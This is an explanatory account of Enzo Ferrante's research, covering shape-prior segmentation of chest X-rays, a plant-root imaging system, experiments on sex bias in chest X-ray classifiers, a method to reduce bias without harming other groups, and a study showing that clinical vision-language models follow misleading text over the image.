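HybridGNet needs landmarks for training, but most datasets have only masks. *Mask-HybridGNet* (Gaggion, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Its main training penalty is the average squared distance from each predicted point to the nearest pixel on the expert's outline, plus the average squared distance from each outline pixel to the nearest predicted point. This penalty alone would let the points bunch together or come out in the wrong order, so further terms favour even spacing, short links between points and smooth curves, much as the penalties in Ferrante's thesis limited stretching and bending. After training, each point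 tends to fall at a similar anatomical place in every patient, even though nobody had marked those places.

On JSRT lungs, the best version's Dice coefficient was 0.975, against 0.973 for a HybridGNet trained on landmarks, so training on masks instead did not reduce accuracy. nnU-Net scored higher on the lungs (0.979) and much higher on the thin collarbones (0.951 against 0.862). It also did better on ultrasound images of the heart, in both overlap and Hausdorff distance.

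The result was very different for fetal heads in ultrasound. After training on three collections together, Mask-HybridGNet scored 0.951 on one of them and nnU-Net scored 0.356. Gaggion and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent annotations, which led nnU-Net to leave some images blank. Mask-HybridGNet can't leave an image blank, which helps if every image contains a head but means it would also outline a head in an image that has none.

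Mask-HybridGNet can also convert a finished nnU-Net mask to landmarks, with an average error of less than one pixel on heart ultrasound. Before the conversion, the team kept only the largest connected piece of each mask. This removes stray patches without a learned prior, but it can't restore a missing part of an organ.

### When a normal outline hides disease

A dark or cloudy area on an X-ray may hide a normal lung, or it may be the disease itself. A shape prior tends to complete the outline in both cases.

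Larrazabal and colleagues examined this with 38 X-rays of tuberculosis patients. Radiologists had drawn "air" masks, which covered only the part of the lungs still filled with air, and "anatomy" masks, which covered the lungs' expected full extent, judged by mirroring the healthier side. Post-DAE moved the air masks towards the anatomy masks, though it could not fully restore the most damaged lungs. The team called this both an advantage and a limitation, and warned that the method may not suit tumours and other lesions, which have no regular shape.

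HybridGNet's outlines were also closer to the anatomy masks, while U-Net's followed the visible air more. Doctors need the first kind of outline to see the lung's full extent and the second to see how much of it still holds air. Gaggion and colleagues suggest running both networks and using the difference between their outlines to estimate how severe the infection is, but they did not test this against a clinical measure.

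The risk is clearer for the heart. Doctors divide its width by the width of the chest, and a ratio above 0.5 can be a sign of disease. The team compared HybridGNet's ratios with two radiologists' measurements on 100 X-rays, half of them labelled as showing an enlarged heart. When trained only on JSRT, where hearts are of normal size, HybridGNet tended to underestimate the ratio, which can put an enlarged heart below the threshold.

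Adding 117 X-rays of enlarged hearts to the training set raised the correlation with the radiologists from 0.70 to 0.85 for abnormal ratios and from 0.80 to 0.88 for normal ones. The added images came from the same collection as the test images, so some of the gain probably came from training on images from the same hospital rather than on enlarged hearts. The experiment also didn't include a pixel network such as U-Net, which might have underestimated the ratio too, so it can't show how much of the original error was due to the shape prior.

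Gaggion and colleagues conclude that a shape prior does not remove the need for varied training data. The same applies to age, since HybridGNet did much worse on patients under 18, who were scarce in its training set. Gaggion and colleagues also warn CheXmask users that the masks follow the expected anatomy even in diseased lungs, and advise them to compare any measurements taken from the masks with manual ones first. The automatic quality check may have the same weakness. It measures how well a mask fits other patients' lungs, so a normal outline drawn over a diseased lung could easily pass. The uncertainty values might reveal such cases, but Cosarinsky and colleagues did not test them separately on diseased lungs.

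The prior is therefore safest when the organ is probably normal and the image is incomplete, and least safe when the doctor needs to know the organ's shape.

### Measuring plants

Ferrante's work on plants also uses segmentation, but without a learned shape prior. *ChronoRoot 2.0* (Gaggion, Boccardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that photographs seedlings every 15 minutes and measures their growth. A Raspberry Pi computer controls four cameras, and infrared light gives the same image quality by day and night. The original ChronoRoot could only separate roots from background, but the new version marks six parts of the plant, including the main root, side roots and leaves.

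It does this with nnU-Net, the pixel network that had outperformed HybridGNet on chest X-rays. The team chose it because it configures itself, so biologists can retrain it for another species without being experts in machine learning. They trained it on 911 annotated images of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, and 480 of tomato. A fixed set of landmarks would suit roots badly because each plant branches differently and keeps growing.

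ChronoRoot 2.0 uses the prior knowledge that a root doesn't vanish between photographs. For roots, it adds a fraction α of the accumulated total *a* to each new mask *s*, so that aᵗ = sᵗ + αaᵗ⁻¹. If α is 0.5, a pixel marked as root in every photograph settles at a value of 2. If a water droplet then hides the root in one photograph, the value falls only to 1, the value of a root pixel that has just appeared.

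## Experiments on bias and his public argument about it

HybridGNet may have done badly on patients under 18 because its training set had so few of them, or because children's X-rays are harder to outline. To find out which, researchers have to vary the make-up of the training set while keeping everything else the same. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this for men and women in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*.

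### Changing only the share of women

The team used two public collections of chest X-rays. The NIH collection has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases, and 43.5% of the images are of women. CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients and is about 40% female. The team built training sets from these collections with different shares of women (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). Each disease appeared equally often in the images of men and women, so a model trained only on women had as many examples of each disease as one trained only on men. The team ran the experiment 20 times with different random selections and confirmed the pattern with three types of network (DenseNet-121, ResNet and Inception-v3).

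They measured the AUC separately for each sex. For example, four ill women and five healthy ones make 20 pairs of one ill and one healthy woman, and if the model gives the ill woman the higher score in 17 of them, the AUC for women is 0.85. The AUC can miss one kind of unfairness. If a model scored every woman 0.1 too low, the women's order and AUC would stay the same, but a hospital using one cut-off for everybody would miss more of its ill women.

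Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the same held in reverse. When one sex made up a quarter of the training images, its average AUC across the diseases was also significantly lower than with a balanced set. But for each sex, training on a balanced set was not significantly worse than training on a set of the same size made up entirely of that sex. The balanced set had only half as many images of that sex, so images of the other sex seem to have been an adequate substitute for the rest.

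Because the team chose the mix and drew the images at random, this is strong evidence that the mix caused the change in AUC, but much weaker evidence about why a model needs images of both sexes. Larrazabal and colleagues pointed to structural differences between male and female X-rays, but did not test that explanation against others. Men and women might also differ in how ill they were when scanned, or in how accurate their labels were, since a program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports.

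The experiment also compared results for the same sex across different training sets, which differs from comparing men with women under one training set. For pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), models did worse on women even when trained only on women.

### Gaps that balance does not remove

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), at the Technical University of Denmark, investigated these remaining gaps in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*. They used the same two collections but took only one image per patient, because some NIH patients have as many as 184 and a few people can therefore strongly influence training. When a patient had several images, the team preferred one labelled as showing the disease, because labelling programs can misread follow-up reports. The programs may label a report of "no change from previous" as "no finding"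 even if the previous scan showed disease.

They trained models on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten different selections of patients, and always tested on equal numbers of men and women. The mix affected the results, for some diseases a great deal. But in most cases the sex with the better results stayed the same whichever sex dominated the training set. For pneumothorax, men had the better results in the NIH collection at every mix, and women did in CheXpert. The team then trained pneumothorax models on balanced sets from each collection and tested them on both. A large gap between the sexes appeared only in tests on NIH images, even when the model had been trained on CheXpert.

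One explanation for such gaps was that breast tissue hides part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped away the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

A fixed biological difference should favour the same sex in both collections, so the reversal is good evidence against anatomy as the main cause. The cropping test is weaker evidence because it removes the lower lungs along with the breasts. Neither result identifies the cause, and Weng and colleagues could only suggest candidates such as label errors and the quality of the recordings. They also kept each disease as common in each sex as it is in the collection. This is realistic, but changing the share of women could then also change the number of ill patients. The 2020 experiment is therefore a cleaner test of the training mix, while the Danish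 one is more informative about the gaps that remain after balancing.

### Ferrante's later position

In 2022 Ferrante, Echeveste and Ricci Lara published a comment in *Nature Communications*, *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, which grouped the sources of bias under data, models and people. Ferrante and Echeveste kept this grouping in a 2024 book chapter, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, but most of the chapter is about how hard it is to establish that a system is biased and to correct the bias without doing harm.

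They are less sure of the cause for chest X-rays than Ferrante's team was in 2020. They suggest that some diseases may be harder to detect in women, citing the breast-shadow explanation and the 2020 results, but then present the Danish findings as a challenge to this view and leave the question open.

They also warn that the measures used in an audit may themselves be biased. If a program misses 20 pixels of an adult's lung that covers 1,000 pixels, and 20 pixels of a child's that covers 250, the Dice coefficient is 0.99 for the adult and 0.96 for the child. The same problem arises when a poorer hospital's machines produce images with fewer pixels. An audit could then report a gap between hospitals that comes partly or wholly from the measure.

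A system that is fair in one hospital may not be fair in another. For example, one that works equally well for boys and girls in a children's hospital may not work equally well for men and women. The new hospital often has no expert labels for checking this, so Ferrante's team adapted reverse classification accuracy, the method used to estimate the quality of the CheXmask outlines, to look for gaps in performance between groups of patients without labels. An audit by sex, age and ethnicity can still miss patients the system fails if they have something else in common, such as a chest tube or a particular brand of scanner.

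Ferrante also changed his view of a common remedy for bias, which is to stop a network from encoding sex or race. In 2021 he listed it among the possible solutions but warned that other variables would still carry the information. By 2023 he had co-written a paper questioning whether networks that don't encode these attributes are fair. If a disease is much more common in one group, a model may need information about group membership to diagnose it well.

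### Helping one group without harming another

The accuracy gap between two groups can be narrowed by making a classifier less accurate for both. Ferrante and Echeveste call this levelling down and note that many popular methods for improving fairness cause it. For example, if a classifier is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, replacing half of its answers with coin tosses lowers those figures to 70% and 65%, which halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off. In medicine, levelling down may also breach the duty to do no harm.

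In *BM-CL* (2025), Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues, including Ferrante, proposed a way to avoid levelling down. They suggested that it is a form of forgetting. A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, and the same may happen when it learns to serve a neglected group better. They therefore combined two existing methods for limiting forgetting with existing methods for reducing bias.

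Training has two stages. The first is ordinary training, stopped early, after which the program measures the accuracy for each group. A group here is a combination of an attribute and a correct answer, such as patients over 65 who have fluid around the lungs. Groups above the average of these accuracies count as well served. With accuracies of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, the average is 0.80, so only the last group counts as badly served. The second stage minimises

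L = L_BM + λL_CL

where L_BM comes from a standard method that gives more weight to neglected groups, and L_CL penalises forgetting. One version of L_CL penalises changes in the model's predictions for the well-served groups. The other adds up Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)² over all the network's adjustable numbers and halves the total. Here θⱼ* is a number's value after the first stage, θⱼ is its current value, and Fⱼ measures how much the well-served groups depend on it. The network can then change the numbers that matter little to those groups almost freely.

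The team tested this on three datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, and a model can classify most of them correctly from the background. The groups in Waterbirds range from 56 to 3,498 images. In CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is linked to gender in the dataset. In CheXpert, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in three age groups.

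Mansilla and colleagues report better results for the badly served groups with no deterioration for the others, though in their abstract they claim only to minimise that deterioration. Only one of the three datasets is medical, and the method needs to know which group each training image belongs to. It also relies on the labels being correct. If a group has poor results because its labels are wrong, which is a real possibility in CheXpert, the second stage could train the model harder on those errors.

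### Models that follow the text over the image

The 2024 chapter described vision-language models, which take in both images and text, as a promising direction for research. Ferrante was later the senior author of *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how easily text misleads these models. The team gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying text, half of them normal, and asked whether each X-ray was normal. They then swapped either the text or the image for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

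These are the accuracies for four of the models. The correct answer is always the original patient's diagnosis, so a high score after the image changes means the model did not use the new image.

| Model | Matching image and text | Opposite text | Opposite image | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
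| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A model that used only the text would get about 83% right with the true text and 17% right with the opposite text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost exactly like this, even though both could get about two thirds of the cases right from the image alone. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, fell from 0.76 to 0.28 with the opposite text. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

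Restrepo and colleagues report that the opposite text overturned 66% of Gemini's correct answers, but their accuracy figures imply about 80% or more. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so at least 66 of every 83 correct answers must have changed. The published figure is probably a share of all cases.

The design favours text because the labels in these collections come from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and the models also receive text from those reports. A model can therefore often match the label without using the image. Relying on the text also makes sense for a model that interprets X-rays poorly, but it becomes dangerous when the text is wrong or belongs to another patient, and nothing in the models' behaviour suggests that they would detect the error.

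Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), a separate group in Seoul, found a similar imbalance with a different design. They built *MC-CXR*, a set of 240 cases in which the X-ray stays the same while the surrounding text or earlier images change. When models switched their answer, the new answer matched the misleading label 74.6% of the time if the misleading material was text and 17.6% if it was visual.

In a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five earlier reports on other examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI. GPT-5 wrote these reports to suggest the opposite of the current diagnosis, for example by describing a normal knee when the chest was abnormal. The best models' scores barely changed. GPT-5 fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85, while LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and a newer version of MedGemma from 0.85 to 0.71. One of the five reports described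 an earlier chest X-ray, which a doctor would consider relevant, so some of the decline may be a reasonable response to conflicting evidence.

The team also worded the same question four ways. Agreement between the answers ranged from 0.05 for the weakest model to 0.80 for Qwen2-VL in the first experiment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the commercial models handled clutter and rewording fairly well, but were no better than the others at resisting false text about the X-ray itself.

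### The argument for general readers

Ferrante (2021) made his public case most fully in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos*, an essay in the magazine *Nueva Sociedad*. He opens with Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist at MIT whose face-detection software worked only when she put on a white mask. He also writes that an article by James Zou and Londa Schiebinger made him realise that the models he was building could be sexist and racist.

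The essay has the same three headings as the later academic work. Under data, he imagines a program that learns to tell dogs from cats using only black dogs and white cats. It will probably call a white dog a cat. His real example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, more than 45% of them from the United States. Systems trained on it recognise a Western bride in white as a bride, but label an Indian bride's clothes as a costume.

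Ferrante explains that a model's fairness can be defined mathematically in several ways, many of which conflict, so somebody has to choose among them. He also argues that a team without enough diversity may never notice a bias, and cites a 2019 report that women wrote only 18% of papers at the leading AI conferences. He rejects the idea that automated systems are neutral, because people choose whom to sample and what to measure. Even if the data accurately describe an unequal society, he argues, nobody is obliged to build a system that preserves the inequality.

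In his introduction to *¿Aprendizaje automágico?*, the popular book he directed, Ferrante explains that the title is a question because machine learning algorithms are not magical, and he wants readers to be able to work that out for themselves. He leaves the ethics to Laura Alonso Alemany, who wrote the final chapter, on fairness and bias.

### What he asks for, and the objections

The 2020 study ends by asking the agencies that approve diagnostic software to include explicit recommendations on gender balance and diversity. In March 2020, Ferrante's team found that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for such software did not list sex among the variables that should describe the sampled patients. However, the pneumothorax models showed that a balanced training set does not guarantee equal results, so a regulator who checked only the balance of the training data could approve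 a system that fails women or reject one that works well for everybody.

Requiring results for each group would be more direct, and Ferrante's 2021 essay calls for audits that consider several attributes together, such as sex and skin colour. His 2024 chapter contains the best case against relying on such audits. The measure may be biased, the result may not hold at another hospital, and the smallest groups may have too few patients for a reliable answer. These are reasons to repeat audits locally, to interpret them carefully, and to doubt that a single audit before approval would protect patients.

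The 2020 team asked dataset builders to make their collections diverse and to record each patient's sex, information that most public collections of medical images then lacked. Recording sex takes little effort, but balancing a collection on everything that might matter quickly becomes impossible. Two sexes, three age bands, four ethnic groups, 14 diseases and five hospitals make 1,680 combinations. Even if the NIH collection's 112,120 images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 67. Ferrante and Echeveste call this an open challenge. The categories can also be inadequate, and Ferrante's website mentions a project he took part in to record gender identity in Argentina's electronic health records without limiting it to two options.

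His third request is for more diverse teams. Ferrante argues that somebody must think of a group before testing for bias against it, as Buolamwini did because the software failed on her own face. Once the group is chosen, a routine test could find the bias whoever ran it, and a diverse team without such a test might still miss it. He and Echeveste accept that diversity does not solve every problem. Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and eight years later the company was still avoiding the error by not letting the software find gorillas at all.

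### Wider AI policy

Ferrante's documented views on AI policy outside medicine are few and general. In the 2021 essay, he notes that governments are starting to see a need for regulation and says the point is to make developers and users aware of AI's limits without obstructing its progress. That December, he gave a seminar on fairness in medical image analysis for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

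The Montevideo Declaration of March 2023 makes some similar arguments. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, reported that more than 100 specialists supported it. The specialists urged governments and companies to put AI at the service of people, consider Latin America's particular problems, and make assessing and reducing risks a basic part of introducing the technology. A member of Argentina's lower house proposed a resolution welcoming the declaration, according to the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del Día Nº 740* (2023). The specialists presented it at Khipu, the meeting where Ferrante had been a keynote speaker in 2021, but that doesn't establish that he signed it.

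The essay, the book's introduction and the 2024 chapter all concern harm from systems that exist or are close to use, and none discusses catastrophic risk from AI. His research comes closer to that subject in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, a 2026 paper he wrote with Fernández Burda, Aranguri and others. It describes a way to make AI models that design proteins less likely to produce toxic ones.
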